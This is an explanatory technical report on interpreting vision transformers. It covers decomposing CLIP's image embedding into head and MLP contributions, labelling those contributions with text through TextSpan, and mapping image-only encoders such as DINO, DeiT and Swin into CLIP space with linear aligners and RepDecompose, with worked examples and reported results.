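# Describing the components of image-only vision models with text by mapping them into CLIP space

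## How CLIP's image embedding is split into parts that text can describe

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that other programs use to classify the picture, find similar ones or locate objects in it. The numbers are unlabeled, and much interpretability research tries to work out what information they carry and which parts of the network contribute it. CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI, is easier to interpret than most because it places images and sentences in the same vector space. Researchers can write its image vector as a sum of vectors, one for each part of the network, and then look for sentences that describe each one.

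Many widely used image encoders, such as DINO, DINOv2 and DeiT, can't be compared directly with text. They are image-only encoders, trained on images alone or on images with class labels, never on captions. To describe their components in words, researchers train a linear map, called an aligner, that converts the encoder's vectors into vectors in CLIP's space, where text can describe them. The descriptions are informative about the original encoder only if the aligner preserves most of the information in its vectors and adds little of its own, and it is far from obvious that it does. This report starts with the method for CLIP itself because everything else builds on it.

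### The space that images and text share

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them, and trained the two encoders on a matching task. At each step the encoders process a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts ($N$ was 32,768). That gives $N^2$ possible pairings, of which only $N$ are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the others. The measure is cosine similarity,

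$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\;\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|},$$

where $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ is the vector for image $I$ and $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ the vector for text $t$. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles; their lengths play no part.

The result is a shared space for both kinds of input, called CLIP space. It allows zero-shot classification, which means classification without further training. Each class is described by a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua", the sentences and the image are encoded, and the class whose sentence is closest to the image is chosen. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older supervised network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

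Each CLIP encoder ends in a linear projection into the shared space. Radford and colleagues dropped the non-linear projection that similar methods used, after noticing no difference in training efficiency. A linear map of a sum is the sum of the mapped terms, so if we can write the image encoder's output as a sum, we can project each term into CLIP space separately.

### Why a vision transformer's output is a sum

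Some CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, an architecture that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The model cuts the image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches becomes a 14 by 14 grid. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, or token, and the model adds a learned vector for the patch's position. The model also puts a learned vector called the class token at the front of the sequence. The class token starts with no image content but gathers information from the patches as it passes through the network, and its final state represents the whole image.

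The tokens then pass through 12 layers in the base model or 24 in the large one. Each layer has two steps. The first is attention, in which tokens exchange information through several attention heads that work in parallel (12 per layer in the base model, 16 in the large one). For each token, a head computes a vector from every token and outputs a weighted sum of these vectors, with weights that add up to 1. The second step is an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately.

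Neither step overwrites its input. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. If $Z^l$ holds all the tokens after layer $l$, and MSA stands for the attention step with all its heads, then

$$\hat Z^{l}=Z^{l-1}+\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1}),\qquad Z^{l}=\hat Z^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat Z^{l}).$$

The class token therefore ends up as its starting value plus everything that each layer added to it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote this out for CLIP and went two levels further down, since the attention output is itself a sum over heads, and each head's output a sum over tokens. With $P$ for the final projection into CLIP space,

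$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P z^0_0+\sum_{l,\,h,\,i}c_{i,l,h}+\sum_{l}P\big[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat Z^l)\big]_{\text{cls}},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}W_{VO}^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}.$$

The index $l$ runs over the layers, $h$ over the heads in a layer and $i$ over the tokens, with $i=0$ for the class token. The initial class token is $z_0^0$, and the subscript cls picks out the class token's column. The weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to token $i$ is $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, and the matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ turns that token into the vector the head adds. Summing $c_{i,l,h}$ over the tokens gives each head's contribution for an image as a single vector. The large model has 384 heads and 24 MLPs. Summing over layers and heads instead gives a contribution for each place in the image, which Gandelsman and colleagues used to draw heatmaps of the regions that match a text.

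The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which is not linear because it rescales a vector using the vector's own mean and standard deviation. The method records those two numbers while the model processes the image, then treats them as constants. It puts the scale factor into $P$ and splits the leftover offset equally among the attention terms, so the sum stays exact for each image.

A more serious limitation is that the formula measures only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 changes the input to every later layer, but the formula counts that influence as part of the later layers' contributions. A head with a tiny direct contribution may therefore still be essential to the model.

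### TextSpan

A head's contribution to one image is a vector in CLIP space, and its inner product with a text's vector gives a rough idea of how far the head moved the image towards that text. One image reveals little about the head, though. TextSpan, the algorithm of Gandelsman and colleagues, takes the head's contributions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ to $K$ images and looks for a set of texts $\mathcal T$ whose directions account for as much of their variance as possible:

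$$V(\mathcal T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-c_{\text{avg}})\big\|^2 .$$

$\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}$ keeps only the part of a vector that the chosen texts' directions can express, and $c_{\text{avg}}$ is the head's average contribution. No formula yields the best set directly, so TextSpan builds one greedily:

1. Encode a large pool of candidate texts with CLIP's text encoder, and project their vectors onto the space that the head's contributions span.
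2. Take the inner product of every text with every contribution, and choose the text whose scores vary most from image to image.
3. Subtract the chosen text's direction from all the contributions and from all the texts.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list has the desired length.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why the subtraction matters. In it, a head contributes (3, 1) for a red ball, (−3, 1) for a red box, (3, −1) for a blue ball and (−3, −1) for a blue box, and the pool holds three texts.

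| Text | Direction | Variance of scores, round 1 | Variance of scores, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a round object" | (1, 0) | 9 | chosen |
| "a ball" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | 0.36 |
| "a red object" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

"A round object" is chosen in the first round. "A ball" ranks second in that round, mostly because it overlaps with "a round object". After the first coordinate is removed, the remaining variance for "a ball" is only 0.36, and "a red object" is chosen second. The two chosen texts together account for all the variance, and the first accounts for nine tenths of it.

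Variance ignores sign, so each text in the list names an axis along which the head's output varies. "A round object" would have been selected just as easily if the model used the head to pick out boxes. The list can also contain only texts from the pool. Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498 sentences from ChatGPT, and after seeing the first batch they asked for more of certain kinds, such as colours and letters.

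### What the method found in CLIP

The experiments used three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues tested which layers matter with mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over ImageNet's validation images and so removes information specific to each image. Ablating every MLP at once lowered the large model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Ablating the attention layers also had little effect until the last four, where accuracy collapsed. They then ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in those four layers of the large model. When they kept only the part of each head's contribution that 60 texts could express, and averaged out everything else, accuracy was still 72.8%. Sentences from ChatGPT did better in this test than common English words or random vectors. However, the score depends on the subspace that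 the texts span, so their wording could be inaccurate without lowering it.

The top texts for head 1 of layer 22 describe shapes, including a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. For other heads, they describe numbers of objects, colours, textures, or places from Arizona to Seoul. Many heads show no theme. The top texts for one in layer 20 include Hungary, New England, a futuristic technological concept and playful siblings. The authors suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack texts that describe them, or that some heads have a coherent role only in combination.

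The best evidence that the labels describe something the model uses comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs on water or land backgrounds, where models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Gandelsman and colleagues identified by hand the heads whose texts were about location and ablated them. In the large model, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads also raised it, to 57.7% in the best of five tries, so not all of the gain came from choosing heads by their labels. In the largest model, ablating the location heads raised accuracy by only six points (37.2% to 43.3%), but ablating random heads did not raise it at all.

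### The encoders that never saw a caption

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) applied this approach to the image-only encoders DeiT, Swin, MaxViT, DINO and DINOv2, but not to DINOv3, which came out a year later.

DeiT keeps the architecture of the base vision transformer and is trained to predict ImageNet's class labels (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020, *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*). Swin (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Swin Transformer*) and MaxViT (Tu, Talebi and colleagues, 2022, *MaxViT*) are also trained on labels but change how attention works.

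Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained DINO without labels in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. They fed different crops of the same picture to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher adds no outside knowledge. DINO still uses the name "class token", although the token doesn't correspond to any class. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) added a second task, in which the student receives an image with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's output for those patches. Their data pipeline used no text or metadata, but it selected web images that resembled curated datasets such as ImageNet, so human categories still shaped the training data. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled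 the method up to 6.7 billion parameters. Long training had been degrading the patch vectors, so they added Gram anchoring, a penalty that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

| Encoder | Training signal | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | class labels | ImageNet (1.28 million) |
| Swin | class labels | ImageNet |
| MaxViT | class labels | ImageNet |
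| DINO | agreement with its own teacher | ImageNet, labels removed |
| DINOv2 | the same, plus masked patches | 142 million curated images |
| DINOv3 | the same, plus Gram anchoring | 1,689 million curated images, plus ImageNet and other sets |

### Two obstacles

None of these models gets a text encoder from its main training. One can split DeiT's final vector into contributions from heads and MLPs, as with CLIP, but they lie in a space with no text embeddings for TextSpan to choose from. A supervised model does have a vector for each of its classes, but these help only with those class names. DINOv3 is a partial exception. *Streamlined Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) describes dino.txt, an extension that adds a text encoder and a vision head of two attention blocks to a large DINOv3 model, and trains both while the original network stays frozen. However, this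 aligns the text with the output of the new head. Because attention is not linear, a contribution from inside DINOv3 does not pass through that head as a separate term that one could compare with a sentence.

For Swin and MaxViT, even writing the final vector as a sum of contributions takes work. Swin computes attention inside small windows, whose position shifts from one layer to the next. Between stages it merges patches by joining the vectors of four neighbours and passing them through a linear layer that halves the combined length. After three merges, the base model has gone from 128 numbers per position to 1,024. Swin also has no class token and averages over all positions at the end. The output of a first-stage head is therefore the wrong size for the final vector, and has to go through each later merge and the averaging to give the head's contribution. MaxViT alternates attention within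 local blocks with attention over a sparse grid that covers the whole image, and mixes in convolutions. The supplement to *MaxViT* writes both kinds of attention as additions to a running total, so the basic structure is still additive, but each addition involves cutting up the image and reassembling it. An ordinary run of such models often doesn't compute the contributions explicitly. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that splitting the vector by hand would require a separate mathematical analysis for every new architecture, so they wrote an algorithm, RepDecompose, to do it automatically.

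## Mapping a whole image representation into CLIP space

RepDecompose yields contributions that lie in the encoder's own space, where there is no text to compare them with. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) had already developed a way to map an encoder's whole representation of an image, though not its components, into CLIP space. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, they trained a single linear layer to turn the encoder's final vector for an image, usually called its features, into the vector that CLIP gives the same image. One can then compare the result with CLIP's embedding of any sentence.

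### Training the aligner

Let $f_s$ be the image-only encoder and $f_t$ CLIP's image encoder, here a base-size vision transformer that outputs 512 numbers. The aligner $h$ is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset, chosen to make the average squared error as small as possible:

$$h(z)=W^{\top}z+b,\qquad \text{error}(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|f_t(x_i)-h(f_s(x_i))\big\|^2 .$$

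The images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are ImageNet's training photographs, and both encoders process each one. The aligner needs no captions or labels, and both encoders stay frozen, so all of the method's information about words comes from CLIP.

In effect this is a separate linear regression for each of CLIP's 512 numbers. If the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{ss}$ of the source features is invertible, the solution is

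$$W=\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\Sigma_{st},\qquad b=\mu_t-W^{\top}\mu_s,$$

where $\Sigma_{st}$ is the covariance between the source features and CLIP's, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the two averages. The aligner therefore reflects only how the two sets of features vary together over the training images. Moayeri and colleagues used gradient descent instead of this formula and needed about six passes through the data. They first had to rescale every encoder's features to the same variance, because some encoders squeeze all images into such a narrow range that rounding errors spoil the fit. For a ResNet-50, which outputs 2,048 numbers, the matrix has about a million entries. That is small by the standards of the field, and in a trial with another image-only network as the target, a fifth of the training images was roughly enough.

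The map is affine because of a concern that a more powerful one might change the meaning of the features. A deep network could compute new concepts from them, so the descriptions would partly reflect the map instead of the vision model. An affine map can only stretch, mix and drop what is already there, although mixing and dropping alone can do a lot of damage.

The method turns a phrase such as "red food" into a vector by inserting it into several templates ("a bad photo of the ...", "art of the ..."), encoding each result with CLIP and averaging the encodings. For a setting such as "in a tree", it also averages over the names of all ImageNet classes, so that the vector does not favour any one object. An image's score is the cosine similarity between this average vector and the image's mapped features. In a ranking of ImageNet's classes by their similarity to "red food", American lobster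 came near the top, and the lobster photographs with the lowest scores showed uncooked lobsters.

### How closely the mapped features match CLIP's

Moayeri and colleagues measured the fit in two ways, both on images that the aligner had not seen. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the target's features that the map predicts. For one coordinate of the target, with true values $y_i$, predictions $\hat y_i$ and mean $\bar y$,

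$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect map scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Retained accuracy measures whether the mapped features still work for classification. If $g_t$ is the target model's classifier,

$$\text{retained accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy of } g_t(h(f_s(x)))}{\text{accuracy of } g_t(f_t(x))}.$$

If a target classifies 60% of images correctly from its own features and 48% from the mapped ones, its retained accuracy is 0.8. The table gives averages over groups of encoders. The robust ResNets are trained to withstand small malicious changes to the image.

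| Encoders | $R^2$, into CLIP | Retained accuracy, into CLIP | $R^2$, from CLIP | Retained accuracy, from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNets | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Robust ResNets | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Supervised vision transformers | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Self-supervised ResNets | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Self-supervised vision transformers | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
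| CLIP models | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

A linear map from one CLIP model to another (last row) reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.77, so 0.71 is surprisingly good for self-supervised vision transformers such as DINO, which never saw a caption. Supervised vision transformers, which include DeiT and Swin, did worst on both measures, so translated descriptions of those two deserve more suspicion than descriptions of DINO.

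Retained accuracy depends partly on the source encoder, and it can exceed 1. Supervised vision transformers mapped into the space of robust ResNets scored 1.08 because the ResNets' classifier was more accurate on the transformers' mapped features than on the ResNets' own features.

Mapping in the other direction, from CLIP to other models, worked less well. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's relatively short vectors, because predicting many numbers from few is harder for a regression. They tentatively give the same reason for why mapping text vectors into the image-only encoder's space and comparing them with images there was less effective than mapping the images into CLIP's space.

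But size can't be the whole explanation. Three of the four self-supervised vision transformers in the study are small models with 384 numbers per image, fewer than the 512 of a base-size CLIP transformer, but this group had the lowest retained accuracy from CLIP, at 0.46, with an $R^2$ of 0.72. A map can evidently predict most of the variation in a model's features and still lose over half of the model's classification accuracy, because $R^2$ gives the most weight to the directions in which images differ most. A high $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence that a particular description is right.

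The principal components of a feature space are the directions along which the features vary, ordered from most variation to least. When a map was fitted between the top 40 components of one model and the top 40 of another, the first component often corresponded closely to the first, the second to the second, and so on. This held among CLIP models, among supervised ResNets, and among self-supervised ResNets, but not among supervised vision transformers.

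### Zero-shot classification through the aligner

Close agreement between vectors doesn't guarantee that words will match the right images, so Moayeri and colleagues tested that separately. They ran CLIP's zero-shot classification with the mapped features in place of CLIP's image vectors. The image-only encoders had about 25 million parameters each and had trained only on ImageNet. The researchers compared them with the CLIP model whose text encoder supplied the text vectors. That model has about 80 million parameters, and they intended it as a rough upper bound.

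One group of tasks used coarser categories than ImageNet's own. On a task with 17 classes, self-supervised vision transformers reached 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 6%. As the paper stresses, these encoders had received no supervision about any classes. However, the aligner learned from CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photographs, which carry a great deal of information about categories, so CLIP acted as a teacher on the same kind of images as the test. Still, a linear map can't add a distinction that the features lack, so the result is good evidence that DINO-like training produces features from which a linear map can predict categories such as turtle and lizard.

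The 85% result is not evidence that the encoder uses those categories. A network can carry information about snow in the background that never affects which breed of dog it predicts. The test also doesn't show where the information comes from, because the final vector of a vision transformer is the sum of the contributions from all its heads and MLPs. A head labelled "reptiles" might add most of the relevant signal or none of it without changing the 85%.

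The encoders also did well on images unlike those in ImageNet, such as tiny pixelated photographs, and in a few cases beat CLIP. Their results on simpler concepts were more mixed:

- **Colours.** Most encoders beat the CLIP baseline, which led the authors to suggest that CLIP may be less sensitive to colour. But the test set had 11 images, each a plain patch of one colour, so a single patch moves the score by nine points.
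- **Textures and shapes.** Results were far better than chance.
- **Digits.** Most encoders scored barely above chance on handwritten digits and house numbers. One robust ResNet did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits, though still far worse than CLIP, which struggled too.

The paper's explanation for the digit result is that models trained on ImageNet may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, since this would hardly help them on ImageNet. That may well be right, but the aligner was also trained on ImageNet, where images seldom differ mainly in their digits, so it may not have learned to pass that information on. A failure after translation into CLIP space doesn't show whether the model or the aligner is responsible.

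The way the aligner is trained seems to matter. In a variant from the same study, the aligner learned to place each labelled image near the text vector of its ImageNet class name instead of imitating CLIP's image vectors. Across two ResNets and two vision transformers, this raised zero-shot accuracy by about 5 points on tasks related to ImageNet and lowered it by about 11 points on unrelated ones. The encoders were identical in both conditions, but the aligner could lose information that didn't help to separate the thousand class names. A researcher looking only at the translated features would therefore have underestimated how much information the encoders captured. For those who care most about faithfulness, the conference version of the paper suggests replacing the labels with the source model's own predictions, which Moayeri and colleagues say also avoids the need for labelled data.

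### Attributes and a concept bottleneck

A more detailed test used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes with human annotations for 28 attributes, such as wings, wheels and colours. Moayeri and colleagues mapped the features of a supervised ResNet-50 into CLIP space and used the similarity to each attribute's text vector as a detector. The average AUROC was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors for parts of objects were the best, some of them nearly perfect, and those for colours were the least reliable. The weakness on colours seems inconsistent with the good result on colour patches, unless recognising a screen of pure red is very different from noticing that a car is red.

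They then built a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores an image on named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A linear layer on the 28 similarities reached 93.8% accuracy on the ten classes, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier given the true human annotations.

Such a model is useful because it shows how much each concept added to a decision. In one example the model mistook a truck for a ship, and the concept that most favoured "ship" was the colour blue, presumably because of the sky. However, this explanation applies to the new classifier trained on the similarities, and the original ResNet-50 may not have had the same problem. The 93.8% is also weaker support for the labels than it looks. Imperfect detectors did almost as well as perfect annotations, so the scores probably carried information about the class beyond the named attributes.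 Even 28 arbitrary directions might separate ten classes as different as trucks and deer, and a comparison with random directions would show how much the words contribute.

The mapping may also help compare datasets and search for images. Photographs in ObjectNet, a test set taken inside people's homes, scored higher on "indoors" than ImageNet's did, as expected. An image search scored "dog", "beach" and "sunset" separately and kept the images that passed all three thresholds, because CLIP's text encoder gives the words in a long query uneven weight and often ignores "not".

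### From vectors back to words

Text-to-Concept needs someone to think of the right phrase first, so the same paper also tries the reverse, concept-to-text, in which a language model produces the word. Moayeri and colleagues decoded vectors from the final layers of three ImageNet classifiers. Each of these layers holds one vector per class, and the classifier predicts the class whose vector has the largest inner product with the image features, plus an offset. They rescaled these vectors to match the spread of ordinary image features, mapped them into CLIP space and passed them to ZeroCap, a captioning method that steers the language model GPT-2 towards a CLIP vector. GPT-2 completed the phrase "Image of a" with one word. Two paid raters per class then compared the word with a collage of images from that class.

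| Raters' answer | Swin | ResNet-50 | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word describes the main object | 69.5% | 71.4% | 60.5% |
| It describes the main object or a similar one | 84.6% | 88.4% | 76.5% |
| Anything except "unrelated" | 94.5% | 95.1% | 92.2% |
| Both raters gave the same of four answers | 56.1% | 56.9% | 48.5% |

The paper's headline figure of over 92% is in the third row, which uses a lenient criterion. It counts "freeway" as a success for a water tower if a rater thought that freeways were common in the pictures. The first row is a fairer measure of whether the method names the class. Some of the decoded words fit very well (all three models gave "monastery" for monastery), while others are hard to explain, such as "3", "glucose" and "neuron" for a ballpoint pen.

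Some of these errors may come from treating a class vector like an image. The aligner learned to map image features, but the classifier uses a class vector by taking its inner product with those features. A linear map preserves inner products only if it is orthogonal, so a mapped class vector may not point towards the images that the classifier assigned to its class.

### The same aligner in 2025 and 2026

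These results all date from 2023 and cover encoders such as DINO and DeiT, but not DINOv2 or DINOv3. The aligner has hardly changed since. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) fitted one from a small ResNet to CLIP, both with 512-dimensional representations, and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.786 on RIVAL10, slightly above the 2023 averages. In *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) use the same least-squares objective to save computing time. Their aligner computes an approximate CLIP vector from a network's features for an image, so they don't have to run CLIP. They do the same with SigLIP, a later model trained on images and text.

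Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, added a second map from CLIP back to the original encoder to check which concepts survive the round trip. They trained linear detectors for concepts in the original space and applied them before and after the round trip. On one hand-picked set of images, the average score for horns fell from 0.77 to 0.65 in a small ResNet. In VGG19, an older network whose features have 4,096 numbers, it fell from 0.99 to 0.44, while the score for wings rose from almost zero to 0.33. They attribute this to compressing 4,096 numbers into 512. With so few images, this is only a sanity check, but it showed both the loss of one concept and the addition of another.

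Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, object to what Text-to-Concept feeds into the aligner. In their example, a classifier recognises a cat, and Text-to-Concept explains the decision with the word "cushions". The picture did contain cushions, so the word may describe the features accurately, but it doesn't explain why the classifier answered "cat". Their method, TEXTER, first tries to isolate the features behind the decision and then applies the 2023 aligner, in some cases with the weights that Moayeri and colleagues had released. FaithTrace, from *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), also trains its aligner with the 2023 objective. In all five works, the aligner receives a complete feature vector, in which the contributions of every part of the network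 are already mixed together.

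## Splitting other vision transformers and mapping each part

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe individual attention heads instead of the whole feature vector. They use RepDecompose to split the vector into contributions from the model's components, then use CompAlign to learn a separate linear map from each contribution into CLIP space, where TextSpan can label it. The encoder stays frozen.

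### Walking back from the output

Deep learning software records every operation a network performs on an input, along with the earlier results that operation used, in a computation graph, which training needs to work out how to change the weights. RepDecompose uses this graph to split the output into components. The algorithm starts at the operation that produced the final vector $z$ and moves backwards, handling each operation according to its type.

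| Type of operation | Example | What RepDecompose returns |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | the softmax that produces attention weights | the result as a single piece |
| Linear, one input | multiplication by a weight matrix | the pieces of the input, each put through the operation |
| Linear, one input, removes a dimension | averaging over positions | a separate piece for each entry along that dimension |
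| Two inputs | addition to the residual stream | the pieces of both inputs |

The last three rows rely on the defining property of linear operations, $f(a+b)=f(a)+f(b)$. The pieces add up to the right total at every step, so their final sum is $z$. Someone still has to program how each type of operation splits, but vision transformers share a fairly small set of operations.

The paper's appendix goes through one attention-MLP block of an ordinary vision transformer. Let $X$ hold the tokens that enter the block, one per row. The block and the layer normalisation after it compute

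$$z=\mathrm{LN}(X+A+M),\qquad A=[H_1,\dots,H_m]\,W_o+b_o,\qquad H_h=\alpha_h V_h,\qquad M=G\,W_1+b_1 .$$

$A$ is the attention output and $M$ the MLP output. Head $h$ outputs $H_h$, the product of its attention weights $\alpha_h$ and the value vectors $V_h$ that it computes from the tokens. The heads' outputs stand side by side in the square brackets, and $G$ holds the activations of the MLP's hidden layer. RepDecompose takes this apart from the outside in:

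1. The last operation is layer normalisation, which is non-linear. Under the rule in the first row of the table, the walk would end right here and return all of $z$ as one piece. RepDecompose therefore borrows the workaround of Gandelsman and colleagues and, with the recorded mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as constants, turns each of the $n$ pieces $x$ into $(x-\mu/n)/\sigma$.
2. Behind the normalisation is an addition, which separates the MLP output $M$ from $X+A$.
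3. $M$ is a matrix multiplication plus an offset. Behind that comes the MLP's activation function, which is non-linear, so the walk stops on this branch and $GW_1+b_1$ becomes the MLP's contribution.
4. On the other branch, a second addition separates $A$ from $X$.
5. Inside $A$, the algorithm reaches the point where the network joined the heads' outputs end to end. Joining vectors is the same as padding them with zeros and adding: $(2,5,1,4)=(2,5,0,0)+(0,0,1,4)$. Multiplying each padded vector by $W_o$ gives one contribution per head, and each head receives an equal share of the offset $b_o$.
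6. A head's output is itself a sum over tokens, because $\alpha_hV_h$ equals the first column of $\alpha_h$ times the first row of $V_h$, plus the second column times the second row, and so on. Each term is what one token sent through the head. The attention weights come out of a softmax, so the algorithm leaves them as they are.
7. The value vectors depend linearly on the normalised tokens, and the walk could go on through them into earlier layers. Before starting, however, RepDecompose detaches the graph at the input of every component, and the walk ends there.

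RepDecompose does not detach the residual stream. In a model with many blocks, $X$ is the sum of everything that earlier blocks added, so the algorithm continues along it until it has collected those contributions too.

The equal shares in steps 1 and 5 are a convention. Subtracting each piece's own mean instead would give the same total, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The two versions differ along only one direction of the space, so the choice probably matters little for the descriptions.

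Detaching the graph matters much more. Without it, the algorithm would also return terms such as $c_{j,i}$, the effect of component $i$ on the output through a later component $j$. The number of these terms grows quickly with depth. Balasubramanian and colleagues consider the indirect terms essential for a full picture of how a model works, but they leave them for future work and list the restriction to direct contributions as their first limitation. Even with these terms, the account would be incomplete under the rules above, because the walk stops at every softmax and so would not count an early head's influence on where a later head attends. Most work in the field still uses direct contributions. For example, *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which analyses the weights of CLIP's heads without image data, starts from the same sum.

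The split into tokens has a similar caveat. The token in step 6 is an input to the head, and by a late layer it has collected information from the whole image. A heatmap of these terms shows where in the grid the head picked up information, which may not be where that information was in the photograph.

### A numerical example

Take an invented model with a single block, two heads, two tokens (the class token and one patch) and vectors of four numbers. In head 1, the class token gives weight 0.75 to the patch and 0.25 to itself. After multiplication by $W_o$, the value vectors of the patch and the class token are $(4,0,0,0)$ and $(0,4,0,4)$. The head therefore adds

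$$0.75\,(4,0,0,0)+0.25\,(0,4,0,4)=(3,1,0,1)$$

to the class token. The table shows this contribution with the others, leaving out the offsets.

| Part | Before layer normalisation | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | (1, 0, 1, 2) | (0, −0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| Head 1 | (3, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −0.5, 0) |
| Head 2 | (0, 2, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) |
| MLP | (2, 3, 0, −1) | (0.5, 1, −0.5, −1) |
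| Sum | (6, 6, 2, 2) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

The sum $(6,6,2,2)$ has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so the network outputs $(1,1,-1,-1)$. RepDecompose subtracts $4/4=1$ from every number in each of the four parts and then divides by 2, so the results add up to the output.

The split describes the vector that the network produced on this run, but it doesn't give the exact output the network would have produced without head 1. Subtracting head 1's final contribution from the output leaves $(0,1,-0.5,-1)$. Deleting the head and normalising what remains, $(3,5,2,1)$, instead gives about $(0.17,1.52,-0.51,-1.18)$, because the mean and standard deviation have changed. The two vectors point in nearly the same direction, but the second is a third longer. In a real network, deleting the head would also change the MLP's input.

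### Windows, pooling and merged patches

DeiT, DINO and DINOv2 consist of blocks like the one above. Swin and MaxViT need a few more operations, nearly all of them linear.

Swin's windows are the easiest part to handle, because cutting the grid of positions into windows, shifting it and putting it back together only rearranges vectors. Attention inside a window works as before, with fewer tokens. Liu and colleagues add a learned bias for the relative position of two patches, but do so inside the softmax, so the recorded attention weights already include it.

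Patch merging takes more work to handle. In Swin, an attention head adds a vector at every position of the grid. Joining neighbours' vectors is equivalent to summing padded vectors, so RepDecompose can pass the head's additions through the merging layer separately, with the rest of the stream set to zero. The resulting grid has half as many rows and columns, and its vectors are twice as long. After the last merge, they are the same length as the final vector.

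Pooling changes what counts as a direct contribution. DeiT's output is the class token, so a head contributes directly only through what it adds to that token. Whatever the head adds to the patch tokens can reach the output only through later heads, and the method leaves it out. Swin averages over all positions at the end,

$$z=\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}z_p ,$$

so everything a head adds anywhere in the grid counts, divided by the number of positions $N$. Direct contributions therefore cover more of what a head does in Swin than in DeiT, which makes it risky to compare the two models head by head.

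MaxViT's two kinds of attention also rearrange positions, apply attention and rearrange them back. Its convolutional blocks are harder to split. *MaxViT-UNet* (2023), which builds a medical imaging model from MaxViT blocks, describes how the first convolutional block of each stage halves the resolution. A shortcut around the convolutions pools the incoming grid and projects it to the new width. If the pooling takes averages, both steps are linear, so contributions from earlier stages can pass through. The convolutional branch contains non-linear steps. Balasubramanian and colleagues keep each convolutional block whole but acknowledge that a finer split may be possible.

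### How many components

Splitting everything would produce a very large number of pieces, so the paper treats attention heads and MLPs as the smallest units and splits only the last layers of each model.

| Encoder | Layers split | Components | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, DINO, DINOv2 | last 10 | 65 | 5 × (12 heads + 1 MLP) |
| Swin | last 12 | 134 | 2 × (32 heads + 1 MLP) + 4 × (16 heads + 1 MLP) |
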